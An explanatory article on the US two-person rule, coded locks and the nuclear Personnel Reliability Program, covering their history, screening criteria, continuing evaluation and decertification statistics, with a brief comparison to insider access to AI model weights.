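# The two-person rule and personnel reliability programs for nuclear weapons

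## What the two controls are and how they began

The two-person rule and the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) are US military controls on individual access to nuclear weapons. Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone where they could tamper with a weapon. The PRP is the Defense Department's system for certifying people for nuclear duties and continuously evaluating them. The military treats both as part of nuclear surety, its term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The Army regulation that implements the PRP, for example, is titled *Nuclear Surety*, and it stayed in force after the Army gave up custody of its nuclear weapons.

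Both controls address the insider threat, the risk that someone with authorized access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake. A nuclear weapon has to work when a valid order arrives, so people must load, guard, test and repair it, and hold its codes. Any of them could misuse the access their job requires. Fences and armed guards do little to prevent this, because these people are authorized to be there.

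### What each control does

The PRP controls who may perform nuclear duties. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993), a directive to all the services, limits those duties to people who have shown "the highest degree of individual reliability." The department put this standard in writing, rather than leaving it to each commander's instinct, because so many people had access to the weapons. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, put the number at about 120,000 for American weapons. Screening can keep an unstable applicant away from the weapons, and continuous evaluation can take a certified technician off duty when that technician starts drinking heavily. Neither reveals what a certified technician does while handling a warhead. Abrams quotes an observation from 1963 that the most dangerous situations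 in the navy had involved people who seemed psychiatrically healthy when they first took up sensitive duties.

The two-person rule, which the Air Force calls the "two-person concept", is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon, its delivery system or a critical part, according to the Air Force statement Wellerstein (2018) quotes in *Two-man rule*. A competent colleague can stop a saboteur or a tired sergeant who is about to connect the wrong cable. But the colleague must notice the problem, be willing to object, and not be part of the plot. Pairing people does not ensure the last two, so the military pairs only people it has already certified.

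The definition of "access" in the Department of Defense's 1993 directive shows how closely the two controls fit together. A person has access only when near enough to a weapon to tamper with it or damage it undetected, so someone who stands next to a warhead under escort normally does not have access.

Two people acting together can defeat the rule, even if both are honest. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, describes how a gang robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. The robbers seized relatives of two officials who both held keys to the vault. The officials went to work the next day, waited until their colleagues had left, and let the gang in. The gang took £26.5 million. Background checks look for debts, crimes and mental illness, and would not obviously have helped against a threat to someone's family.

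The two-person rule is also easy to confuse with the launch procedure familiar from films, in which two officers turn their keys to fire a missile. In Titan II silos, Wellerstein notes, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both. For the land-based missiles of the 1980s, Abrams counts four officers in two separate control capsules who each had to decide to launch. These procedures rest on the same idea as the two-person rule, but they are for launching nuclear missiles in war, which has never happened, while the rule controls access to weapons during routine inspection, movement and repair. Writers who date "the two-man rule" do not always say which of these they mean, which accounts for part of their disagreement.

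### From bank vaults to missile shelters

Pedersen traces two-person control to the protection of money, though it is often taken for a Cold War invention. His earliest detailed case is a failure. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway Company carried gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris in safes that each had two locks with different keys. The company kept the keys apart, in London and in the port of Folkestone, so that nobody on the train could open a safe. When the boxes reached Boulogne, one weighed about forty pounds less than it had in London. Edward Ager, a career criminal, later confessed. A railway employee had given him a wax impression of the London key, and Ager had made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which another employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. The theft succeeded because of corrupt staff and careless storage of a key, not because the locks failed.

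The earliest written advice that Pedersen found on guarding against this kind of compromise dates from September 1904, when a committee of the American Bankers' Association reported in New York on safe-deposit companies. It recommended that two people be present whenever a vault was opened or closed, and that a company never keep a key to a box once a customer had rented it. The committee had seen attendants with both keys take out and replace boxes while the customer was out of sight. It worried mainly about liability, because a company whose clerk could open a box alone would struggle to prove its innocence if a customer claimed that jewels had vanished. By 1914 the National Safe Deposit Company could tell a court that opening a box routinely took "the joint act of the customer and the Company".

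The question became pressing for nuclear weapons only in the late 1950s, when both their design and their locations changed. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which published a declassified safety history by the former Sandia official William Stevens, the newer "sealed-pit" designs had their fissile material built in, and the military was placing them overseas and on high alert. More people now worked near complete weapons and farther from Washington. Reiter, in *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, adds that civilian control, which President Truman secured by law in 1946, eroded during the 1950s as commanders gained more freedom to act.

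At RAND, a research institute that then worked for the Air Force, Fred Iklé studied the danger of an unauthorized detonation. He later recalled, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that sometimes a single airman might have had access to a weapon. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958), a research memorandum he wrote with colleagues, proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more use of environmental sensors, which in a missile complete the arming circuits only during the launch. These mechanical measures respond to the risk that someone with legitimate access is disturbed or disobedient.

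Within about a year, the Air Force's Air Defense Command was dealing with that problem on a deployed weapon. In September 1959 it began to deploy BOMARC, a nuclear-armed missile meant to destroy bombers approaching the industrial northeast of the United States. Crews kept the missiles in concrete shelters, ready to launch within two minutes and, in a later version, within thirty seconds. In *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, the command's historian, Ray, sorts the dangers into faulty equipment, human error, and deliberate acts by saboteurs or "persons of unbalanced mentality". He also records a motive similar to that of the bankers. An accident might lead Congress to ban nuclear weapons from American soil and allies to withdraw their permission to keep them abroad.

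To guard against deliberate tampering, the command enforced what it first called the "buddy system" and then the "two-man concept". At least two people who understood the task had to be present before anyone could reach a warhead for any purpose. The December 1959 interim safety rules for arming the missile restated this requirement. Launching the missile also required cooperation between people at the missile site and people at a distant direction center, where computers guided the region's air defense.

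In January 1962 a safety survey of the later BOMARC model at Langley found a gap in these arrangements. One person who knew the system could conceivably launch a missile alone, from either the site or the direction center, for instance by inserting a false track, marked as hostile, onto certain computer tapes. The two-person rule had covered the warhead but not the data that could launch it. The command extended the rule to the control equipment and then set up inspection, storage and control procedures for the tapes. A method of requiring a deliberate manual act at both locations before a launch was not settled until July 1963. A blank telephone plug, with a red streamer at least ten inches long attached, was to be kept in the launch circuit at the missile site, and the duty officer was to pull it out only when the direction center gave the order.

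Weapons engineers were arriving at the same idea. In October 1961, the Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* examined how the spread of weapons at maximum readiness affected safety, including the danger of deliberate unauthorized detonation. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the report recommended coded controls and a "two-man rule", under which no one would have access to a weapon alone. Stevens, who finished the report, also worried that military manuals and training explained the weapons so thoroughly that they could show a bad actor how to set one off. He wanted fewer people to receive the manuals and fewer needless details in them. Stevens also describes a switch that applied the rule on strategic bombers. Safety experts thought it was too easy to arm a bomb, so the new switch was mounted apart from the existing arming control and required a second crew member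 to confirm the intent to release the bomb.

### Coded locks

A second person is a weak safeguard if both people belong to a unit that has decided to act without orders, or if someone else has captured the weapon. President Kennedy's advisers thought both were plausible in Europe, because allied forces were to use American weapons deployed on their territory. Officials wanted to guard against an ally seizing a weapon and against "a psychotic attempt to fire one", a phrase quoted by the National Security Archive. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further weapons shipments to European allies until plans for coded locks were under way.

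These locks are permissive action links, or PALs: devices that keep a weapon inoperable until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buy them for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, for American forces as well as allied ones. Attached was a memorandum of 29 May from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four aims that such a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

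1. to protect a weapon against the actions of "an individual psychotic";
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a period of high tension or in combat;
4. to make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought that existing measures had already dealt with the lone psychotic, at least in part. He did not name the measures, but two-man rules like those at the BOMARC sites are the most likely candidates. The available equipment could not prevent seizure by force. That would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock, and those needed further development. He still judged the locks well worth having, because they would give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and would certainly deter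 troops from using their weapons without permission. He did not address the legal and political question, which he considered outside his review.

Under the plan, aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that opened to a preset number. Bombs that could not easily be fitted with one would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part without which the weapon would not work. For these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, crews would store the plugs in self-destructing safes. The plan had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett missile, whose small size posed a separate problem. Wiesner estimated the cost of five programs. The narrowest, at $2.9 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft that stood on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which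 Wiesner priced at $23.4 million and expected to finish in August 1964. The program received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

How much a coded lock protects depends on who has the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it. If a distant headquarters held the code, the soldiers beside the weapon could not use the weapon on their own, but they also could not carry out a valid order unless the code reached them in time. If the American custodian in the field held it, the weapon would be as ready as before but no more tightly controlled. Wiesner presented this choice as reassurance for commanders who feared delay, but it also shows how easily a government could give up the protection in a crisis.

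The two-person idea was applied to the lock's codes as well as to the warhead. Pedersen cites a 1973 Sandia report on how crews changed the codes, in which one man set half of the new code and another man set the other half. Dividing a code or combination so that no one person knows all of it is called split knowledge.

The Navy had no coded locks on its submarines, at least until the late 1980s, and relied instead on the number of crew members needed for a launch. Abrams reports the Navy's claim that at least 30 people had to take part, a figure that others thought too high. A captain and several officers acting together could still launch without permission from above. Coded locks are designed to prevent such a launch, which the two-person rule cannot do.

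### When the controls became binding

The two-person rule predates the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, although an Air Force script dates it to then. Ray places the two-man concept in the interim BOMARC safety rules of December 1959, which the Defense Department gave final approval in February 1961. Ray's account is better evidence than a later summary because it is an official command history that cites the messages of the time. It also agrees with Reiter, who dates the rule to the late 1950s, although he describes it as two people acting together to fire a weapon. Pedersen found no single nuclear origin, and the earliest nuclear document in his review is Kennedy's memorandum of June 1962. That memorandum cannot mark the beginning, because Wiesner wrote in its attachment that the problem of the lone psychotic was already partly solved.

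The two-person rule probably has no single starting date, because it became binding one weapon system at a time. For BOMARC, an Air Force safety group drafted and tested the rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department reviewed them, and the President signed them. Sandia was still recommending a two-man rule in October 1961, nearly two years after the interim BOMARC rules, which suggests that the rule did not yet cover the whole arsenal. The process became more uniform in November 1963, when Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for establishing safety rules for nuclear weapons and their associated systems. The safest claim is that the two-person rule was binding on at least one American weapon by the end of 1959 and spread from there.

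The start of the screening program is harder to date. Abrams quotes its standards from a 1981 Defense Department document, so the PRP was in force by then. The department replaced its directive in December 1985 and again in 1993. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in May 2022, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), a mandatory manual that adds that service's own requirements, now govern the program.

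### A similar question about AI models

Companies that develop artificial intelligence also have to manage insiders. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some employees need access to unreleased models, which the public cannot use, because they have to run them to test and improve them, much as technicians have to handle a warhead to maintain it. The same access could let one employee copy the weights or use the model in ways the company forbids. A developer therefore has to decide whom to trust with an unreleased model, how to notice when someone no longer deserves that trust, and which actions nobody should be able to take alone.

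## Deciding which jobs need certification and screening the people

The PRP covers people only while they hold certain jobs, so a unit first lists the jobs that bring someone close enough to a weapon, or to its codes, to do serious harm. It then screens the candidates for those jobs. The Department of Defense manual sets out both steps, and the Department of the Air Force reprints that text and marks its own additions.

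The Defense Department manual is still current. In July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, still gave Change 4 of May 2022 as the latest version. That change altered only references and office names. The policy instruction behind the manual has not changed since October 2019, according to the companion list *DoW Issuances* from September 2026.

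### Sorting the jobs

The class of most posts depends on whether the job gives access to a weapon and whether the person in it has technical knowledge. In the current Department of Defense manual, access also covers a weapon's critical components and the codes and authentication devices that control its use. The exception for people under escort applies only if the escort is certified and able to detect an unauthorized act, which requires being able to tell a correct procedure from a wrong one.

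"Technical knowledge" here means specifically knowing how to deliberately do something to a weapon that would go unnoticed during normal work and could arm, release, detonate or disable the weapon or make it perform worse.

Someone with both access and technical knowledge holds a critical position, and someone with access alone holds a controlled one. A few jobs qualify for other reasons, such as control of codes or guard duty. The table gives examples from the manual.

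| Job | What decides the class | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Missile crew member | Can cause a launch | Critical |
| Technician who replaces a warhead's limited-life parts | Access and technical knowledge | Critical |
| Communications specialist who distributes codes for the weapons' locks | Control of codes | Critical |
| Crane operator who handles weapons | Access only | Controlled |
| Loadmaster on an aircraft carrying nuclear cargo | Access only | Controlled |
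| Armed guard inside the restricted area | Protects weapons | Controlled |
| Backup guard posted outside the restricted area | No access | None |
| Cook or clerk in a nuclear unit | No access | None |

Missile crew members hold critical positions because they can cause a launch, even though they work in a control center away from the missiles and don't need to touch a warhead. The manual also classifies people who handle the codes for using a weapon, which open coded locks called permissive action links, as critical, but an airman who keeps and issues the keys and combinations that give access to weapons is in a controlled position.

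The officials who oversee this work need certification too. A certifying official is certified at the highest class of any nuclear post in the unit, and an inspector with access is certified at the class of the post being inspected. The Department of the Air Force lets commanders above the level of a wing, its main base-level unit, certify others without being certified themselves, unless they hold a PRP post.

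Bomb disposal technicians hold critical positions if their assigned mission is to make a damaged weapon safe and dispose of it. Those who only provide the first emergency response need no certification. The Air Force does not consider them to have access, although an accident could bring them very close to a weapon. This is likely because any bomb disposal team might be the nearest one to a crash, so requiring certification would mean certifying nearly all of them.

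The Defense Department lets each service write separate reliability rules for the people who guard nuclear weapons, as long as those rules meet its standards. The Air Force has done so for its security forces through a program called Arming and Use of Force, which it describes as functionally the same as the PRP but administratively different. An Air Force guard in a post that the table marks as controlled therefore goes through this program instead of the PRP.

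The Department of Defense restricts both classes to the minimum number of posts that the mission requires. Every year the certifying official must review the list, add any posts the unit needs and cancel those it does not. In the Air Force the official signs and dates this review. The manual does not explain the limit, but the reasons are easy to infer. Each extra post adds another insider and more work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* cites an internal Air Force assessment that the program covered 12,000 airmen in 2012 and required nearly 38,000 hours of work at base level. A certifying official must also have enough personal contact with certified subordinates to keep judging their reliability, which becomes harder as the list grows.

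According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force rewrote its manual partly to remove extra requirements that individual bases had added to the program. The Defense Department now forbids the services and their subordinate organizations to add PRP requirements.

### Screening a candidate

The certifying official decides whether a candidate is reliable enough. In Air Force units at wing level or below, this official is normally the commander or director. The Department of Defense calls the PRP "the commander's program" and holds the commander solely accountable for judging fitness for duty. Before taking up the role, the certifying official must pass a screening by the reviewing official, one level up.

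Others supply the information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides whether the candidate is eligible for a security clearance. A competent medical authority, a health care provider specially trained in the program, identifies medical facts that could affect suitability. The provider passes these facts on with a recommendation but does not make the final decision. Under Department of the Air Force rules, the commander may look at the parts of a health record that contain these facts, with the provider's guidance. A unit PRP monitor tracks the paperwork.

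The background investigation takes longest to arrange because it depends on an agency outside the unit. Critical positions require Top Secret eligibility, and controlled positions require Secret. The Department of Defense normally requires an investigation that closed within the past five years and ended in a favorable decision. The Air Force now enrolls its people in continuous vetting, which checks for new security concerns between investigations. It therefore counts the five years from the close of the investigation, enrollment in vetting, or the signing of the most recent security questionnaire, whichever is latest.

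A break in service of more than 24 months requires a new investigation. The certifying official may also request one after discovering serious adverse information, but the Air Force does not allow this if the vetting system has already reported the information and the clearance agency has ruled on it. People selected for designated posts in nuclear command and control are subject to random polygraph examinations.

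Medical staff then review the candidate's health records. The Department of the Air Force requires a review of all available medical and dental records for anyone who has never held a PRP post. The military may use a service member's records without consent, but it needs authorization from civilians and contractors. If the records are inadequate, the competent medical authority examines the candidate and includes a mental health consultation if needed. Because the check relies first on existing records, it may miss a problem for which the candidate never sought help.

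The certifying official personally reviews the candidate's personnel file, other official records and any local information about the candidate's behavior. The official also interviews the candidate in person. The Department of Defense does not allow this interview to be part of a routine briefing for newcomers. The official uses it to judge the candidate's suitability and to explain the standards and the candidate's new obligations. Certified people must report anything that might affect their own reliability, and their colleagues must report such things about them too.

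Everyone in the program takes drug tests. For a first certification, the Department of the Air Force requires the test between 30 duty days before certification and 30 duty days after it, so an airman can start nuclear work before being tested. If the result is positive and an investigation confirms it, the Air Force has to remove someone who already has access, whereas an earlier test would have let it refuse certification.

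Finally, the candidate must show the potential to become technically proficient in the job. Full proficiency can come later, which makes sense for people who have yet to train on the actual weapons. The certifying official records the decision on DAF Form 286.

### What the official weighs

The Department of Defense sets four qualifying criteria for anyone in a PRP post:

- dependability, mental alertness and technical proficiency suited to the job;
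- flexibility when working conditions change, including in emergencies;
- good social adjustment, emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment and allegiance to the United States;
- a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

None of these has a score or a pass mark, and the manual does not define a "positive attitude." The attitude requirement probably exists because weapons must work when ordered, and a technician who is honest and stable but unwilling to do the job would put that at risk.

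Officials apply the criteria using a list of nine suitability factors. For each factor, the list gives examples of conduct that should raise concern and of circumstances that can mitigate that concern.

| Factor | What raises concern | What can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conduct | Lying, repeated rule-breaking, secrets that invite blackmail | Correcting a false statement before being confronted; removing the source of pressure |
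| Emotional, mental and personality disorders | A professional opinion that a condition may impair judgment; ignoring treatment; poor attitude | A recent professional opinion that the condition is under control; a temporary crisis that has passed |
| Finances | Unpaid debts, fraud, unexplained wealth | Causes beyond the person's control; counseling; good-faith repayment |
| Criminal conduct | One serious crime or several lesser ones; credible allegations, even without charges | An old or isolated offense; acquittal; clear rehabilitation |
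| Drugs | Any misuse; failure to complete treatment | Old or isolated use; completed treatment and a good prognosis |
| Alcohol | Drunk driving, drinking on the job, binge drinking | No pattern or recent problem; treatment followed by at least 12 months' abstinence |
| Sexual harassment and assault | Unwelcome advances, a hostile workplace, assault | Old conduct with nothing similar since |
| Security violations | Deliberate, repeated or negligent breaches | Accident; poor training; isolated lapses |
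| Misuse of computer systems | Unauthorized entry; forbidden changes to data, hardware or software | Lack of intent; a prompt effort to put things right |

The official considers these factors together under what the Department of Defense calls the "whole person concept" and should reach "an overall common sense judgment" on the merits of each case, consistent with national security. Sexual orientation may not count against anyone. The manual sets no fixed weights for factors such as a strong work record or an old arrest.

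Some findings disqualify a candidate regardless of mitigating circumstances. The official must reject anyone who has trafficked in illegal drugs, has a severe substance use disorder, has failed or refused treatment for an alcohol disorder, has lost a security clearance, or has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks. The rule on flashbacks has no time limit, so a single use many years ago is disqualifying. Cannabis use before joining the service does not necessarily disqualify a candidate. The Department of the Air Force also rejects candidates with a confirmed positive drug test.

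The remaining mandatory ground is the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person, which is also among the personal conduct concerns the official is supposed to weigh. In practice, a commander who does not trust a candidate can refuse certification without finding a specific offense. The Air Force limits this discretion by warning officials not to use the PRP for quality control or reject people solely to avoid risk. It also does not treat a refusal as a punishment or as proof that the person is unsuitable for other work.

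There is a good case for leaving this much to judgment. A fixed limit on debt would exclude an airman with large medical bills and accept one with no debts who lies about other things. Automatic penalties might also discourage people from reporting their problems, and the program depends heavily on such reports. But two commanders can read the same file differently. To keep standards uniform, the Department of Defense requires the reviewing official to examine every case in which a commander wants to decertify someone, but it does not require the same review of each decision to certify. Inspectors examine how units run the program, but a commander who is too trusting still faces less routine scrutiny of individual decisions than one who is too strict.

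### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department, which is responsible for the laboratories and plants that build and maintain American warheads, screens people there under its own Human Reliability Program. The rules, in Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover, among others, people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to large quantities of weapons-usable material. Like the PRP, the program combines a security check, a medical check and a judgment by management.

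The Energy Department does not divide the jobs into critical and controlled positions. Everyone in its program needs a Q clearance, the department's counterpart to Top Secret, and must qualify again each year. The medical assessment also includes a psychological evaluation, while the PRP starts from existing health records. The evaluation is more likely to find a problem that the person has never taken to a doctor, but it costs more and gives the psychologist's opinion more influence.

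### Interim certification

Units sometimes need a person before the background investigation is complete. The certifying official can then grant interim certification, but only if the candidate has completed the rest of the screening.

For a critical position, the Department of Defense requires a favorable investigation for Secret eligibility from the past five years or for Top Secret from the past ten. The candidate must not have had a break in service of more than 24 months, and a new investigation must already be open. For a controlled position, a favorable Secret investigation from the past ten years is enough once the unit has requested a new one.

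The Department of the Air Force is stricter and accepts nothing older than five years for a critical position. The commander and the base's information protection office must also read the candidate's security questionnaire and agree that the risk is acceptable. The department allows no interim certification for controlled positions.

The Air Force allows interim certification only for critical positions, the more sensitive jobs. One possible reason is that an airman with interim certification already holds at least a current Secret clearance, which is the full clearance requirement for a controlled position. There is no lower standard for a candidate for a controlled position who lacks that clearance. The Air Force does not give this as its reason, but it fits the rules.

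Entry lists and badges must show which people have interim certification, and the unit must tell their supervisors and the guards who control entry to the weapons. The Department of Defense also forbids a unit to form a two-person team from two people with interim certification.

The manual does not explain the ban on pairing two people whose investigations are unfinished, but the likely reason is that the two-person rule relies on people who have passed the screening. An unfinished investigation might still reveal a foreign contact or a hidden crime. Pairing each newcomer with a fully certified colleague ensures that at least one of them has passed the whole screening.

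### One airman's file

Suppose Senior Airman Dana Reyes maintains conventional bombs at a base with no nuclear weapons, and the Air Force assigns her to a munitions squadron elsewhere to replace limited-life parts in nuclear warheads. The new post is critical because it combines access to the warheads with technical knowledge of them. Reyes has a Secret clearance from an investigation that closed three years ago, and she has never worked with nuclear weapons.

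Under Department of the Air Force rules, someone assigned to a job that needs certification is first screened before moving. A central office, the Administrative Qualification Cell, has 60 calendar days from the notice of assignment to check the person's records against the same standards as a full certification. This makes the Air Force less likely to relocate someone who is ineligible.

Reyes also fills in a new security questionnaire, because she needs Top Secret eligibility. On it she discloses that a credit card debt of $11,000 went to a collection agency two years ago, after her husband lost his job. She has since seen a financial counselor and repaid $4,000. If her file had no suitability factors, the cell could approve it on its own. It could also reject someone of her rank without consulting anyone at the new base. But to approve her despite the debt, it needs a decision from her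 future commander, who will be her certifying official.

The commander has no dollar limit for debt. A history of unpaid debt counts against Reyes, and she still owes $7,000. In her favor, the cause was largely beyond her control, she has had counseling, and she is making a good-faith effort to repay. The commander also checks for signs of gambling or heavy drinking, which would suggest a wider problem. Reyes disclosed the debt on the questionnaire, which also helps her. If she had left it off, the commander would have had to consider dishonesty under personal conduct, which could have been harder to excuse than the debt. The commander accepts her. A stricter commander might have refused because so much of the debt remained, and the manual allows either decision.

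Staff at her old base watch for new problems until she checks in at the new one, and they must pass on anything relevant. When she arrives, staff at the new base review her health and personnel records from the date of the cell's decision onward. The commander then interviews her and asks whether she has kept up the payments. She takes her drug test the following week.

Her Top Secret investigation is still open, but her Secret clearance is recent enough for interim certification. The commander and the information protection office review her questionnaire and judge the risk acceptable. The commander then signs the form. Reyes can now work on a warhead beside a fully certified technician, wearing a badge that shows her interim status. If the investigation's result is favorable, the commander can certify her fully. If the clearance agency denies her the clearance, the Air Force must withdraw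 her interim access immediately.

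## Checking certified people over time, suspending and removing them

A PRP certification has no expiry date. It lasts as long as the certifying official judges the person reliable, and ends automatically if the person moves to a job outside the program. But Senior Airman Reyes could start drinking, fall into debt again or take a sedating medicine the week after her commander signs her form, so the Defense Department requires officials to keep evaluating everyone they certify. This continuing evaluation covers behavior off duty as well as performance at work.

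### Where the information comes from

A certifying official, such as a squadron commander, must observe certified subordinates frequently and consistently. The official cannot personally watch every technician, so he or she also depends on supervisors, colleagues, clinics, investigators and the certified people themselves.

Department of the Air Force rules require certified people to report their own problems and their colleagues' to a supervisor, the unit's PRP monitor or the commander. They must tell the clinic that they are in the program before any treatment, and must report outside care, including remote appointments, if it might affect their reliability. The Air Force may treat a failure to report as a sign of unreliability.

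Reports from peers contributed little during the program's first three decades. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) dates the program to the early 1960s and cites a Pentagon official who told congressional auditors that peers' reports had rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. The department did not require such reports at the time. The GAO report also cites two cases the Navy had investigated. Abrams's *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991) details both cases, which involved certified men at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State.

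Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower in January 1989. For weeks he had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. Fellow servicemen told investigators they had not reported this because he was always "joking around". A year later Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on a missile submarine, shot and killed two crewmates, a pawnshop clerk and then himself. His peers, but not his superiors, knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and talked about having no problem killing anyone.

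The department then drafted a new directive that required personnel to report on their peers, and that requirement still stands. It makes staying silent riskier but makes it no easier to inform on a friend, which the Navy's investigators had noted sailors were reluctant to do.

Clinics learn of medical problems that a commander would struggle to notice. As in screening, the competent medical authority identifies the relevant facts and the certifying official makes the decision. If an Air Force clinic prescribes a psychoactive, narcotic or sedating drug that could impair critical decisions, it must notify the official immediately. The official must learn of any relevant condition before the person next performs nuclear duty. The clinic may describe the problem in general terms to protect the patient's privacy. When a victim of sexual assault chooses to report confidentially, the medical authority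 can advise a suspension without revealing the reason.

Every certified service member in the Air Force takes a drug test each calendar year. They are also continuously vetted and fill in a new security questionnaire every five years. An airman who fails to submit the questionnaire can lose access to classified information and the nuclear post. People in some command-and-control posts also take random polygraph examinations, which focus on counterintelligence. The services once applied the five-year cycle much less uniformly. GAO found around 1991 that the Army reinvestigated everyone in critical positions every five years, the Air Force reinvestigated only its military personnel in those positions, and the Navy reinvestigated nobody.

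Dumas (2001) pointed out in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* that mass urine screening could cheaply detect marijuana, opiates and amphetamines but not LSD, which can cause flashbacks months after the last dose. That may help explain why the program bars anyone who has ever used a drug like LSD.

If an active-duty airman spends more than 60 calendar days on deployment, temporary duty or leave with no one able to evaluate them, staff must screen the airman's personnel and health records since the absence began. The commander then interviews the airman before nuclear work resumes. For reservists and members of the Air National Guard, the limit is 75 days without nuclear duty or training, and the unit must tell the people who control entry to the weapons. Neither group has to be certified again.

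### Suspension, decertification and reinstatement

Suspension takes someone off nuclear duty without starting decertification. Many people may recommend it, but only the certifying official can order it. The official must tell the person and their supervisor why. A suspension lasts up to three months at first. The official can extend it in three-month steps to a maximum of one year, or end it at any point if the problem has gone away. Under Air Force rules, if the problem still affects reliability as the one-year limit approaches, the official must complete decertification before that limit.

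The official must suspend a certified person in some cases. Suspected suicidal behavior requires suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. A diagnosis of alcohol use disorder or an incident involving alcohol also requires suspension, although the official can judge how serious it is and what should follow.

Revoking a person's certification, called decertification, requires two officials. The certifying official first concludes that the person no longer meets the standard, and has 15 working days to explain the reasons in writing. The reviewing official then examines the case and may ask the person or the doctors for an explanation. If the reviewing official agrees, the decision goes on the person's permanent record. If not, the Air Force destroys the case file. According to Abrams, the department had by 1991 dropped a requirement that a medical authority confirm aberrant behavior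 before an official could disqualify someone for it.

Reinstatement needs approval from much higher up. The Department of Defense reserves the decision for the head of the military department or agency, and in the Air Force a headquarters policy office decides. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a certifying or reviewing official can submit the request, generally because the individual has asked for it. The original problem must have ended or, in the Air Force, become mild enough not to impair reliability. The person then goes through the initial screening again. Sending the decision to headquarters probably helps prevent a local commander from reinstating a technician just because the unit is short of them.

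Suppose Reyes has dental surgery in her second year, and the clinic prescribes an opioid painkiller. The clinic notifies her commander, who suspends her until she has finished the tablets. Some months later the police arrest her for drunk driving, and the commander has to suspend her again. A doctor diagnoses moderate alcohol use disorder. If she completes treatment, shows that she has changed her habits and receives a favorable prognosis, the commander can put her back to work. If she stops attending treatment, the commander must decertify her. She could then ask for reinstatement only after completing at least an intensive outpatient program, complying strictly with aftercare for a year and passing a psychological evaluation.

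Under Defense Department policy, revoking a certification is "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action". Reyes could still face a court for the drunk driving, but in a separate process. This separation helps encourage people to report their own problems, which the program depends on. Even so, Reyes would still have some reason to stay silent, because decertification would end the job she trained for and leave a permanent entry in her file.

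### How many people the program has removed

Abrams obtained the department's annual reports and published the totals for 1975 to 1990. The rate in the last column is the number of people decertified divided by the number in the program that year.

| Year | Decertified | In the program | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5,128 | 119,625 | 4.3% |
| 1976 | 4,966 | 115,855 | 4.3% |
| 1977 | 4,973 | 118,988 | 4.2% |
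| 1978 | 5,797 | 116,253 | 5.0% |
| 1979 | 5,712 | 119,198 | 4.8% |
| 1980 | 5,327 | 114,028 | 4.7% |
| 1981 | 5,235 | 109,025 | 4.8% |
| 1982 | 5,210 | 105,288 | 4.9% |
| 1983 | 5,085 | 104,772 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 3,766 | 103,832 | 3.6% |
| 1985 | 3,293 | 101,598 | 3.2% |
| 1986 | 2,531 | 97,693 | 2.6% |
| 1987 | 2,524 | 94,321 | 2.7% |
| 1988 | 2,294 | 82,736 | 2.8% |
| 1989 | 2,392 | 76,588 | 3.1% |
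| 1990 | 1,900 | 66,510 | 2.9% |

From 1975 to 1990 the services decertified 66,133 people, an average of 4.0 percent a year. The rate was 4.6 percent through 1983 and 3.0 percent after that. At 4 percent a year, about 15 percent of people would lose their certification during a four-year tour, assuming the risk stays the same each year. The program shrank by 44 percent, which Abrams attributes to fewer weapons, fewer storage sites, and alarms and cameras that took over work from guards.

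| Cause of decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence on duty | 5,146 | 8% |

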